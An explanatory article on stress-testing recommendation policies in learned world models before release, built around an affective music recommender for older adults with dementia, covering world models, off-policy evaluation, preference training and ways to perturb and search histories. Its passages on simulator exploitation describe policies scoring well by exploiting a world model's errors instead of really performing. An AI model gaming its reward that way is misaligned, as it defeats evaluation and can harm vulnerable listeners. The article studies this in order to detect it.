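# Stress-testing a policy in a learned world model before release, and turning what it finds into guardrails

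## What is a learned world model, and why test a policy in one before release?

Stress-testing in a learned world model is a way to look for bad behaviour in an automated decision system before it is used with real people. Developers fit a model to records of how users responded to past choices. They then let the new system make choices inside that model, starting from unusual situations, and watch where it goes wrong. The method suits systems that choose repeatedly and react to what happens, such as a music app picking the next song or a robot arm choosing its next movement. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for a music recommender whose listeners include people with dementia. Most of what researchers know about how far to trust such tests comes from other recommenders and from robotics.

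### One session of five songs

Suppose a music app plays a listener five songs in a row. After each song, the app records the listener's response, which is how much of the song they played and any like or dislike they gave. The *history* is the record of songs and responses so far. The *policy* is the rule or model that uses the history to pick the next song. The policy already running in the app is the *production policy*, and the logs record its picks and the responses to them. If it never played a certain song to new listeners, the logs don't show how new listeners respond to that song.

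A *world model*, or learned simulator, is trained on data to predict what will happen after an action, given the history before it. Here each action is a song, so the model might predict how a listener will respond to a loud march after three particular songs and the listener's reactions to them. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that produces plausible futures counts as a world model only if those futures depend on the action in a way that helps decisions. For example, a model that had learned only that people feel calmer after twenty minutes of listening, whatever plays, might predict moods fairly well but would be useless for comparing two policies.

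Policy and world model together form a loop. With $h$ for the history, $a$ for the action, $y$ for the predicted response, $\pi$ for the policy and $W$ for the world model, one turn is:

$$a_t \sim \pi(h_t), \qquad y_t \sim W(h_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, y_t)$$

The policy picks a song and the world model predicts the response, so no real person takes part. The song and predicted response go at the end of the history, which the policy reads before it picks again. Five turns give a five-song *rollout*, the length Chan and colleagues use. When the policy picks the fifth song, four of the responses it reads are predictions, so an early mistake in the world model can affect every later pick and prediction.

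A world model usually compresses the history into an internal summary and predicts from that. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two histories can lead to the same reward prediction but differ in a detail that determines whether an action is safe. For example, a summary may contain enough to predict whether a listener will finish a song but omit signs that the listener was already agitated.

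### Planning, training and evaluation

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways of using a world model, and the same model can serve in all of them.

In planning, the running system uses the model to compare possible actions before each choice. In *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave an existing recommender in place and build a controller around it. In their interactive experiment, the controller compares nine candidate lists at each step, including the recommender's own. It predicts how each list would affect properties such as repetition and variety one step ahead, and replaces the recommender's list only if another should do better on the target without losing too many clicks. It then observes the feedback and repeats the process.

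During training, a policy can practise on a world model. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) freeze a model of user engagement and have a policy propose several items for the same history. The model predicts the feedback to each item, and the policy learns using those predictions as rewards. Real users can't provide this comparison because no one reacts to several different next items at the same moment. The trained policy can keep biases it learned from the world model even if it never uses the model again.

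In evaluation, developers use the world model to test a finished policy, not to choose actions. Wang and colleagues say the value of the result depends on whether the model is independent enough of the policy and whether the simulated conditions cover those the policy will meet. The music recommender is weak on independence because Chan and colleagues use the same world model to train the policy and to stress-test it. An error that made the policy look better than it was during training may well do the same in the test.

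### Looking for the worst session instead of the average one

A policy is usually scored by sampling starting histories in the proportions found among real users, running rollouts from them, and averaging the outcomes. A stress test is also a form of evaluation, but it starts from histories chosen because they are odd or extreme, and searches for any that lead the policy past some limit.

A small average change can include large changes for a few people. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy raises predicted arousal (how activated rather than calm a person feels) by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 990 of 1,000 listeners, and by 0.6 for the other ten. The average rise is about 0.026, and someone who saw only that figure would not suspect that ten listeners were badly affected.

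In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), Yao, Halpern and colleagues use the example of a food recommender to argue for looking beyond the average user. Even if only a few people are prone to skipping meals for dessert, it is worth knowing whether the system would encourage them. The researchers also ask whether new users with short histories have a different experience from established ones, which an overall mean would not show.

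Chan and colleagues apply the idea using *synthetic histories*, which no real user produced, and *perturbed histories*, which are real histories altered in a controlled way. Their examples are listeners who begin a session in an atypical mood and *cold-start users*, about whom the system knows little or nothing. They check whether the policy narrows to a tiny part of the catalogue or causes large swings in arousal. A failure found this way can be turned into a *guardrail*, a constraint on the deployed policy that applies regardless of what it would otherwise recommend.

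A stress test needs the world model to be roughly right on rare histories, where it has seen the least data. Estimating an average instead requires accuracy on common histories, and errors in opposite directions may cancel. But a stress tester does not need to know how often a failure would occur, since one credible case is enough to start an investigation. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests game-like and control agents in this way, treats testing as a capability separate from policy learning. Its world model starts from a candidate set-up of the environment, imitates the trained agent's actions, and predicts whether the episode ends in failure.

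### Four ways to judge an untried policy

Developers had ways of judging new policies long before they had learned simulators. The most trusted is the live experiment, usually an A/B test, in which some users get the new policy, others keep the old one, and the developers compare outcomes. It requires few assumptions because real users are responding to the whole product. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, call it the gold standard but report from their work at YouTube Music that users given a poor policy may leave, and that statistically significant results take time and large samples. *AlignUSER* (2026) adds ethical and privacy constraints. Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*, note that a live experiment gives no control over variables such as user preferences.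 This limit matters especially for stress tests, because a developer cannot arrange for a hundred unusually agitated listeners to arrive, and it would be wrong to try.

Live testing is especially hard to justify when users can't object to what the policy does. In an ordinary experiment, users can skip a song they dislike, and the developer can learn from the skip. LUCID, the company whose recommender Chan and colleagues describe, plays music to older adults, many of them living with dementia, who may be unable to skip a song or tell anyone that it distresses them. If they can't, the song plays to the end and the log records only that it finished. Chan and colleagues conclude that training and stress-testing have to happen offline, though they still regard live evaluation under clinical oversight as the last step. Testing offline spares listeners this distress, but the world model's training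 data still lacks the complaints they couldn't make.

New users raise a milder version of the problem. YouTube Music asks them to pick artists they like and adjusts the artists it shows based on their earlier picks. Each person does this only once, so, as Hsu and colleagues observe, a bad experimental version leaves no chance to recover, whereas a regular listener who gets a poor recommendation will get new ones tomorrow.

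The main alternative that needs no new exposure is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would have done from logs that an old policy produced. Its basic tool is reweighting. If the new policy would choose a logged action more often than the old one did, that record counts for more; if less often, for less. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

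$$\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in record $i$, for instance 1 if the listener played the song and 0 otherwise. Reweighting needs no theory of why people like what they like. It does need the old policy to have tried, at least sometimes, everything the new one might do.

That condition often fails. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with three items and therefore six possible orderings. The old policy always shows the same ordering, which the new policy shows only a tenth of the time. The other five orderings have no defined weight, so the estimator in effect scores nine tenths of the new policy's behaviour as zero. Large commercial systems often run deterministic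 policies like the old one, because choosing randomly among so many items is inefficient and risky. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds that entirely new actions also cause bias, and that small logs combined with large sets of actions cause noise.

Even when the condition holds, reweighting can need a lot of data. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 items, with a new policy that spreads its choices over the best ten. With logs from a policy that already favoured promising items, 1,000 observations gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from uniformly random logs. Sequences need even more data because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is five times as likely as the old one to pick each of five songs in a session, that session gets a weight of 5⁵, or 3,125, and can determine the whole estimate. Because reweighting only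 uses sessions that took place, it also can't show how the policy would handle a history nobody has had, which rules it out for most stress tests.

A simulator can start from any history its developers choose. In a hand-built simulator, people write the rules. RecSim (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), released at Google, lets a developer specify what users and items are like, how a user chooses from a list, and how the user's interests or satisfaction change afterwards. These assumptions are open to inspection, but the simulation is less realistic, and RecSim explicitly did not aim for high fidelity to all user behaviour. Some stress tests need little realism. Yao and colleagues deliberately used crude test users, such as one who always accepts the top recommendation, because a user with no preferences shows where the recommender leads when nobody resists it. Mood is harder to simulate, because testing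 for swings in arousal would require someone to specify how each song affects each listener, which the developers do not know.

A learned simulator uses data to fill the gap. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) criticises traditional user simulators for needing either predefined rules or large amounts of training data, and notes that it is often hard to see why the simulated users behave as they do. Testing a new policy this way also relies on a more basic assumption, that the simulator generalises. Hsu and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one production policy's logs often fails to predict responses to a new policy, because the new policy creates situations the old one never did. Reweighting also fails in these situations because it has no weight to give, while a world model still returns a number that looks reliable. Hsu and colleagues therefore collected data under several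 policies. They also connected the simulated users to YouTube Music's production system, since much of what a user sees comes from components other than the policy under test.

Stavinova and colleagues call simulators a compromise between off-policy evaluation and live experiments, which seems fair for average performance if the simulator is good. Simulators vary widely in quality. When *UserArena* (2026) ran one pair of ranking policies through eight of them, the simulated difference between the policies ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the difference in a real A/B test. Simulators have a clearer advantage for stress tests, because only a simulator can produce the unusual histories on demand, and only a learned one can estimate responses that nobody knows how to write down as rules.

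### From game monsters to simulated listeners

Hou and colleagues trace the term "world model" to work from 1943. By 1990, researchers were using neural networks to predict an environment and plan in it. The modern form owes much to *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 random plays of a video game where monsters throw fireballs, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained a policy entirely inside the model. In the real game, the policy survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 required to count the game as solved.

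In early runs, the researchers found that the policy moved in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all. When they turned the model's randomness almost off, the monsters failed to fire whatever the policy did. A policy trained under those conditions lasted 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the game, slightly worse than acting at random. Scoring well by exploiting a world model's errors is now called *simulator exploitation*, and it is a constant concern with any policy that learns in one.

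Recommender research began with hand-built simulators. In 2019, the developers of one of these, RecSim, listed fitting user models to usage logs as future work. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021), which presents RecSim's successor, describes the gap between simulation and real applications as increasingly important. Large language models then offered another way to simulate users. In *RecoWorld*, a blueprint from Meta without experimental results, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) have a language model play a user who clicks, skips, and can ask for something more interesting before giving up. The engagement model of Li and colleagues, from September 2026, is closer to a world model in the strict sense, because it infers how a particular user responds from that user's history and applies this to items the user has not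 yet seen. They report that its rewards let a policy of 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, match or beat much larger language models on recommendation tasks.

These systems predict behaviour, mostly clicks, viewing and whether the user stays. In May 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no earlier recommender world model that also predicted how listeners would say they felt at the end of a session.

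## What did the music recommender that uses this method do, and what did it show?

Chan and colleagues' Affective Music Recommendation System (AMRS) runs on LUCID's platforms and picks songs for their expected effect on the listener's mood. The researchers explain in detail how they built its world model, trained a policy in it, and compared that policy with three others in simulation, but they cover stress-testing in only two sentences.

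### Listeners, moods and logs

Alongside older adults with dementia and similar conditions, LUCID serves wellness users, who are ordinary consumers looking for music to energize them, help them focus, calm them or send them to sleep. The company worked on its recommender with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to Mila's *Unlocking AI's Mental Health Potential*, the partnership began in 2022 with a project that mapped musical features to emotions, and two later projects rebuilt LUCID's recommendation and curation systems. Some of the company's music now counts as treatment. CIRMMT's *Transforming music into medicine*, a Montreal research centre's announcement of a lecture by two LUCID executives, describes the company's Resonance Rx as an FDA-registered medical device that patients can get by prescription and Medicare reimburses. (Registration puts a device on the US regulator's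 list. It does not mean that the regulator has approved it.)

Chan and colleagues describe mood with two numbers, arousal and *valence*, which is how pleasant a feeling is. *MeloTune* (2026), a paper on a music app that forecasts its user's mood, traces the pair to the psychologist James Russell, who in 1980 placed feelings on a plane with valence and arousal as its axes. Contentment at bedtime has high valence and low arousal, excitement is high on both, and agitation has low valence and high arousal. The scheme is coarse, since fear and anger share a corner of the plane even though a carer would respond to them differently.

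*EE-Motion* (2026) estimates these numbers live from a consumer headset that records brain activity. MeloTune uses data a phone can log, such as plays, skips and any mood the user enters. AMRS learns from listeners' reports after a session. A report is more direct evidence of how someone feels than a skip is, but many sessions end without one.

LUCID's logs contained 57,822 interactions between 939 users and 6,988 songs over 8,784 sessions. This averages six or seven interactions per session and about eight per song. The logs also contained 5,319 post-session reports of valence and arousal, roughly one for every eleven interactions. Each report covers a whole session, so the world model has to compare sessions to infer which song calmed or upset the listener.

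All the data came from one platform and one production policy. Chan and colleagues also caution that whether someone played a song is an imperfect sign of whether they liked it.

### How the world model predicts a response

The world model takes a listener's history as input in the form of a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers that stands for one event. Some tokens represent songs and the listener's feedback, and others mark the boundaries between sessions. The researchers represented songs using MERT, an existing audio model that turns a recording into numbers describing its sound. This gives even a rarely played song a usable description, which an arbitrary ID number would not.

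The model must also represent listeners it has no data on. *EE-Motion* points out that recommenders that store a profile for each user need compute-heavy retraining, or a special extra step, whenever a new user arrives. AMRS avoids this by representing users through their histories.

The tokens pass through a causal transformer, the type of network behind most language models. "Causal" means that each position can use information only from earlier ones, so a prediction about the fifth song can't use anything that happened after it. In the deployed version, which the researchers call factorized, the network condenses the history into a single embedding, or list of numbers. A prediction head combines this embedding with a candidate song to predict engagement, rating, valence and arousal. This saves computing time because the system can process a listener's history once and then score thousands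 of candidate songs in parallel.

Training reduces the error on all four signals together. For a mix of continuous numbers and a yes-or-no rating, the usual loss, leaving out any weights on its terms, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[(\hat e_t - e_t)^2 + m^{r}_t\,\mathrm{BCE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + m^{s}_t\big((\hat v_t - v_t)^2 + (\hat \alpha_t - \alpha_t)^2\big)\Big]$$

where $e$ is engagement, $r$ the rating, $v$ valence and $\alpha$ arousal, and hats mark predictions. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Each $m$ is 1 where the log contains that label and 0 where it doesn't, so a missing mood report does not count as an error.

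To measure accuracy, Chan and colleagues split users into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, keeping all of each person's data in the same set. They repeated this with ten random splits. Each test set held about 94 people whose data was not used in training.

The researchers compared eight versions of the model and chose the one with the best average rank across the four signals. The table below gives its accuracy, averaged over the ten test sets, with the standard deviation between test sets in parentheses. For three signals the measure is R², the share of the variation the predictions account for. Always guessing the average would score 0, and less accurate predictions would score below 0. For ratings the measure is AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen liked song above a randomly chosen disliked one, so random guessing would score 50%. The last two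 columns are for versions trained and tested without some of the inputs.

| Signal | Measure | Deployed model | Without user history | Without feedback signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | R² | 16.4% (7.1) | −1.4% | 5.4% |
| Rating | AUC | 74.1% (7.8) | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| Valence | R² | 42.6% (10.3) | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Arousal | R² | 37.9% (18.4) | 4.6% | −0.5% |

Mood was easier to predict than how much of a song someone would play. The scores for valence and arousal are below those in standard research on emotion in music, where models reach about 50–65% for valence and 60–80% for arousal. But those models predict one agreed label per clip, while Chan and colleagues were predicting how a particular stranger would feel after a session. The accuracy for arousal also varied a lot between test sets. Each set had only around 530 mood reports, so the accuracy may have depended heavily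 on who was in it.

Chan and colleagues argue that these figures are good enough because the recommender only has to rank candidate songs, not predict exact moods. But R² alone doesn't show whether the model can rank songs well. A model could get a high R² by learning that one person usually reports feeling cheerful and another doesn't, and still be no help in choosing a song for either of them. AMRS shows some sign of this, since withholding the recommended song from the model barely changed its accuracy.

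The columns for the reduced models matter for stress tests on new users. Chan and colleagues call their protocol "strict cold-start" because the test users are absent from the training data, but the model still receives those users' earlier songs and reactions. A person opening the app for the first time has no such history, so the scores without user history are the better guide for them. Those scores are close to what guessing the average mood would achieve. A stress test that starts from an empty history would therefore base the rest of its rollout on almost uninformative predictions.

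### From a copy of the old policy to a new one

The researchers first used behaviour cloning to train a policy, named Copycat, to imitate the production policy. Given a history, Copycat learns to predict which song the production policy played next. Starting from this clone keeps the new policy near choices that real listeners have already heard, where the world model has the most data.

Copycat reproduced listening well for users in its training set. Its ten top-ranked songs included at least one from the user's own log 94% of the time. For test users the figure was 28%, far above the 4% for random picks but still a loose imitation. This affects how to read the results because Chan and colleagues compare their new policy with Copycat, not with the production policy itself.

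To improve on the clone, they needed a definition of a good song. They used a weighted sum of the world model's four predictions:

$$U = \lambda_v \hat v + \lambda_a \hat \alpha + \lambda_e \hat e + \lambda_r \hat r$$

The reported experiments used weights of 0.5 each for valence and arousal and zero for engagement and rating, so the policy had no direct incentive to play songs that people would like or finish.

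The formula also rewards higher arousal as much as higher valence. In an invented example, the model predicts a valence of 0.60 and an arousal of 0.30 after one song, for a utility of 0.45, and a valence of 0.45 and an arousal of 0.65 after another, for a utility of 0.55. The second song scores higher, although it would leave the listener feeling worse and more keyed up than the first. That might suit someone who has asked for energy, but it is wrong for someone trying to sleep or for an agitated person with dementia. For future work, Chan and colleagues list switching the weights according to the listener's stated intention and sequencing songs to lower arousal towards sleep.

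The utility then decides between pairs of songs. Starting from a logged interaction, the researchers replace the song with other candidates and use the world model to score them. The song with the higher utility becomes the preferred one, $a^+$, and the other becomes $a^-$. They train the policy on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that other researchers first developed for language models. Its standard loss for one pair is

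$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred song more likely than the clone did and the other song less likely.

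The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the clone. Suppose the clone gives each song a 1% chance, and training moves the preferred song to 2% and the other to 0.5%. The loss starts at 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1, this change lowers the loss to 0.22, and moving the policy further would lower it only a little more. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss only falls to 0.63, so training keeps moving the policy away from the clone. Chan and colleagues describe this constraint as a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

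The pull seems to have worked as intended, since the DPO policy moved away from the clone without losing what it had learned from it. On test users, the share of top-ten lists containing a song from the person's own log fell from 28% for Copycat to 19% for the DPO policy, which is still well above the share for random picks.

### Four policies in the same simulator

Chan and colleagues compared four policies on five-song rollouts that started from test users' histories. Random draws songs uniformly from the catalogue. Greedy scores every song with the world model and plays the one with the highest predicted feedback. Copycat is the clone, and DPO is the clone after preference training. The researchers averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds.

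| Policy | Predicted valence | Predicted arousal | Predicted rating | Predicted engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.876 | 0.643 |
| Greedy | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.782 | 0.572 |
| Copycat | 0.480 | 0.433 | 0.866 | 0.765 |
| DPO | 0.499 | 0.449 | 0.830 | 0.725 |

Relative to Copycat, preference training raised predicted valence by 4.0% and predicted arousal by 3.7%, but lowered predicted rating by 4.2% and predicted engagement by 5.2%. The researchers had left rating and engagement out of the utility to check that the policy did not damage them, and they consider the drops small and acceptable. But the drops are about as large as the gains. Rating and engagement are also the signals the app records most often, while it records valence and arousal only about once every eleven interactions.

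All these differences between Copycat and DPO are statistically significant across the five runs, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run. This doesn't show that the world model is right, because every run used the same one for training and scoring. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect simulator exploitation. They trust the size of the gains less than the general pattern, in which DPO improves what it was trained to improve and loses a little elsewhere.

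Without the pull towards the clone, Greedy's choices narrowed to a tiny part of the catalogue. It had by far the highest predicted valence and arousal, but the lowest predicted engagement of the four policies. If the world model is right, these listeners would feel best while playing the least of each song. That could happen if, for instance, people skip through songs that still lift their mood. But Greedy could equally have found songs whose mood predictions are too high, and the rollouts can't distinguish between these explanations.

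Random's scores are also odd. Chan and colleagues attribute its low mood predictions to the world model falling back towards the average for unfamiliar combinations of song and history. That average should resemble the moods in the logs. The production policy created those logs and Copycat imitates it, so the average should be somewhere near Copycat's 0.480 for valence. Random's 0.202 is less than half of that. Random songs might really make people feel much worse, or the model's predictions for them might be poor.

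### What LUCID has tested on people

None of the figures in this comparison come from people listening to the new policy's choices. Chan and colleagues describe AMRS as a deployed system, but the live evaluation they call for has not yet been done.

LUCID has taken part in trials with people, but to study other questions. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New clinical trial by TMU and LUCID find new method to significantly reduce anxiety* (2026) reports a study of 144 adults with moderate anxiety who were already taking medication for it. The researchers randomly assigned them to 24 minutes of pink noise, or to 12, 24 or 36 minutes of music combined with auditory beat stimulation, which embeds rhythmic pulses in the sound. The music reduced anxiety more than the noise did, and 24 minutes worked about as well as 36. This is evidence that LUCID's music can help anxious people, but it doesn't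 show whether one way of choosing the next song is better than another, because the trial compared music with noise and sessions of different lengths.

A dementia trial tested something closer to the recommender. A trial-register entry that Syfrah reproduces describes a completed study, with a target of 48 participants, of music and beat stimulation that LUCID's AI system selected. The comparison group listened to audiobooks. Caregivers rated each participant's anxiety, agitation and mood before and after every session, which helps when participants may be unable to report distress. The trial began in May 2023, three years before Chan and colleagues described AMRS, and it compared curated music with speech, so even a clear success would not show whether the DPO policy is safer or more helpful than the production policy.

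Mila goes further and says that LUCID's technology has shown results similar to those of medication in multiple clinical trials. Mila is a partner in developing the company's treatments, and its claim is about those treatments in general, so it isn't evidence of how the policy behaves with unusual listeners.

### Two sentences on stress-testing

In their two sentences, Chan and colleagues suggest testing atypical moods and cold-start users, and looking for coverage collapse and large swings in arousal. As guardrails, they suggest a "maximum per-step arousal delta", which caps how far arousal may change in one step, and a minimum coverage floor, which sets how much of the catalogue the policy must keep using.

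They report no results from such a test. They don't say how many histories they tried or how often a policy failed, and they give no value for the arousal cap or the coverage floor. They also don't report running a policy with either guardrail attached, which would show whether the guardrail prevents the failure and how much it reduces the predicted benefit. Under future work, they say a lightweight re-ranker could enforce coverage floors by reordering the policy's choices before the listener hears them.

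Most of the safeguards they report using apply during training. They trained the policy without real users, started it from Copycat and penalised it for moving too far from it. They also monitored the diversity of its choices and its similarity to the production policy. They call these measures necessary but not sufficient, and none of them would stop the finished policy from playing a particular song to an agitated listener.

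Greedy's collapse is the closest result to a failure that a stress test might find. It shows that rollouts in this world model can expose a policy that plays almost nothing but a few songs. But the researchers included Greedy as an extreme baseline, and it collapsed in ordinary rollouts from logged histories. A stress test is meant to show whether altered histories reveal problems that ordinary ones miss, and the researchers present no such comparison.

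The arousal cap is also harder to apply because it limits the change at each step, while the logs contain arousal reports only for whole sessions. A developer would have to rely on the world model's estimate of what each song contributed. LUCID's therapeutic approach already includes a similar idea, the iso principle, which CIRMMT's lecture announcement lists among the foundations of the company's platform. In music therapy, this means starting with music that matches a person's current mood and moving gradually towards the mood the therapist wants. A step-size limit would specify how gradual the change should be, but neither the announcement nor Chan and colleagues give a figure.

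## How are synthetic and perturbed histories made and searched?

Chan and colleagues don't explain how to produce the unusual histories they would test. Researchers who test aircraft software, driving systems and other recommenders have worked out most of the details. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a starting history, either a stretch of a real user's record or an empty one.
2. Alter it in some definite way, such as raising the arousal the listener reported before the session.
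3. Run the policy in the world model from the altered history.
4. Score the rollout for the bad behaviour in question. If it didn't fail, record how close it came.
5. Keep the failures, check them, and group the ones that look alike.

Suppose a listener's record holds 40 songs, and the listener reported an arousal of 0.40 before the latest session. The tester changes the arousal to 0.95, leaves everything else alone, and lets the policy pick five songs. The tester then repeats the run with the original value. If the policy fails only in the altered run, the change in arousal triggered the failure. Without the second run, the tester couldn't tell whether the policy would have failed for this listener anyway.

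Chan and colleagues already have most of what a stress test needs. Their ordinary rollouts start from windows of 10 to 100 tokens, cut from random points in a listener's log. A stress test would also alter these windows, score the rollouts for failure, and search for the windows that lead to it.

### Ways to alter a history

An empty history represents someone opening the app for the first time, and a truncated one represents someone who has used it a little. *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm* (2025) truncates histories by drawing a set number of interactions at random from a real user's record and putting them back in time order. This preserves the usual mix of popular and obscure items, so it is a fair way to measure how much history a recommender needs. It imitates newcomers less well, because a real newcomer's first five songs probably come from one evening, while five songs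 drawn at random may be spread over a year. Keeping only the user's first five songs would be more realistic.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) distinguishes between giving a trained model an empty history and training a model without histories. Chan and colleagues' low scores without user history come from a model trained without it, so they don't show what the deployed model predicts from an empty history, which a stress test on new users depends on.

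Testers can also swap in another user's history, as might happen if residents of a care home shared a tablet. The swapped history is still realistic. In *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026), a ranking score fell from 22.4 to 16.3 with an empty history and slightly further, to 15.7, with another user's history of the same length.

A tester can set an extreme starting mood in AMRS by changing one number, because the tokens that mark the start of a session hold the valence and arousal the listener reported beforehand. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) build their whole method on edits like this in *Where World Models Break*. They describe each input as a set of named fields, each with its own allowed values, and change one field at a time. Every edited input can still run, and if the result changes, the tester knows which field was responsible.

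Missing feedback is just as easy to create, because AMRS tokens include flags for which signals are present. Switching off the rating flags imitates a listener who never uses the like and dislike buttons. Contradictory feedback takes more thought to design. One example is a history in which every song plays to the end but the listener reports feeling worse after each session, as might happen with someone who can't skip.

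Contradictory records are worth testing separately from gaps because they can do more damage. *HyperHarness* (2026), which adapts a language-model agent to a user's records, compares the two. On one of three datasets, replacing half the text with irrelevant catalogue text lowered the score by 9.16 points more than deleting it did. On the other two, the system mostly tolerated moderate noise.

To simulate a sudden change of taste, the tester rewrites part of the history. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that explain recommendations by replacing up to half of a shopper's interactions with items from other categories. In a separate test, it adds a few items from categories the shopper rarely uses, as happens when a family shares an account. The musical equivalent might be months of dance music followed by ten lullabies. A policy could ignore the lullabies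 or never play dance music again, and the developer should decide before the test which of these counts as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues apply each alteration at five levels of severity. The models' explanations before and after the change had an average similarity of about 0.51, where 1 means identical, and similarity was only 1.7% lower at the most severe level than at the mildest. This may mean that the models' wording varies a lot between runs even when the history hardly changes. Running the models twice on the unaltered history would show how much of the difference comes from that variation.

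The last kind of alteration combines traits that are common separately but rare together, such as a first session in sleep mode with high arousal, low valence and no ratings. Five fields with six possible values each give 7,776 combinations, which a learned simulator could probably run in full, but ten such fields give about 60 million. *Generating Synthetic User Populations via World Simulation for Privacy-Safe AI Evaluation*, by Venkatanarayan, Liu and colleagues, describes another way to produce combinations, in which a system creates artificial people from aggregate statistics and lets them interact over time in a simulated world. When a model fails on one of them, a developer can read the whole history without seeing a real person's data.

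### Keeping altered histories plausible

An altered history has to be unusual enough to reveal something that ordinary tests miss, but plausible enough for the failure to matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many settings a tester can almost always force a failure. For example, if an oncoming car swerves into its lane at the last moment, no driving system could avoid the crash. A listener whose arousal jumps between 0 and 1 every session would make any music policy look erratic. A world model also has the least data on implausible histories, so an apparent policy failure may be a prediction error.

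One remedy is a likelihood limit. The tester fits a model of how probable different histories are and accepts an altered history $h'$ of length $n$ only if

$$\frac{1}{n}\log p(h') \ge c$$

Dividing by $n$ matters because a long history is almost always less probable than a short one. The limit $c$ could be the value that 99% of real histories exceed.

A simpler rule compares the altered history with real ones and accepts it only if its nearest real neighbour is close enough:

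$$\min_i d(h', h_i) \le r$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance between histories and $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the real ones. The rule gives the tester a real listener to compare with the synthetic one, but it is only as good as $d$. If $d$ gives little weight to mood, a history with an impossible mood will pass as long as its songs look normal.

Testers can also avoid editing altogether and draw new users from a generator trained on real ones. Hsu and colleagues built one for YouTube Music's simulated newcomers. It first draws facts that the app can observe, such as location and device, written $c$, and then adds favourite artists $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ one at a time:

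$$P(c, q_1, \ldots, q_K) = P(c)\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(q_k \mid c, q_1, \ldots, q_{k-1})$$

The generator draws each artist based on those already drawn, so a synthetic user's tastes fit together as a real person's would. The researchers trained it on the artists that users played most in the weeks after joining. Anyone who quit the app on the first day left no such record, so the generator probably underrepresents the newcomers whom the app served worst.

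None of these checks measures how common a history is; as Shi and colleagues write, "Validity does not imply prevalence." A strict plausibility limit can also remove the histories of the people the test is meant to protect. If only a few listeners in the logs have severe dementia, their histories will look improbable and lie far from most others. It therefore seems better to rank failures for review by plausibility and discard only histories that could not occur.

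### Random sampling, ranking and evolutionary search

Random sampling is the simplest way to search. The tester draws histories, runs them all and counts the failures, which also gives a failure rate for that population of histories. The drawback is that rare failures take many runs to find. If one history in 1,000 leads to a failure, the tester needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. That may be practical in a learned simulator, where a rollout takes little compute, but it is much less practical in a detailed physical simulator, where a single test can take tens of seconds.

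Ranking reduces the number of full tests. The tester draws a large pool, uses a cheap model to predict which candidates are likely to fail, and runs only the top of the list. The risk is that the cheap model overlooks a whole type of failure. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, guard against this by mixing predicted failures with random cases:

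$$q(h) = \epsilon\, p(h) + (1-\epsilon)\, p\big(h \mid f(h) > \tau\big)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the natural distribution of starting conditions, $f$ is the predicted chance of failure and $\tau$ is a threshold. With probability $\epsilon$, the tester runs the first condition drawn from $p$. Otherwise, the tester keeps drawing until $f$ exceeds $\tau$. Every test is plausible because its starting condition comes from the natural distribution, and the unfiltered tests can reveal failures that the predictor misses. The tester also uses the results of completed tests to correct the predictor.

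Evolutionary search keeps the histories that came closest to failure, makes small random changes to them or combines parts of two, tests the results, and repeats. Hill climbing follows a single history, changing it in whichever direction brings it closer to failure. Both methods need a score that distinguishes a near miss from a safe run, and both can get stuck producing slight variations of one failure.

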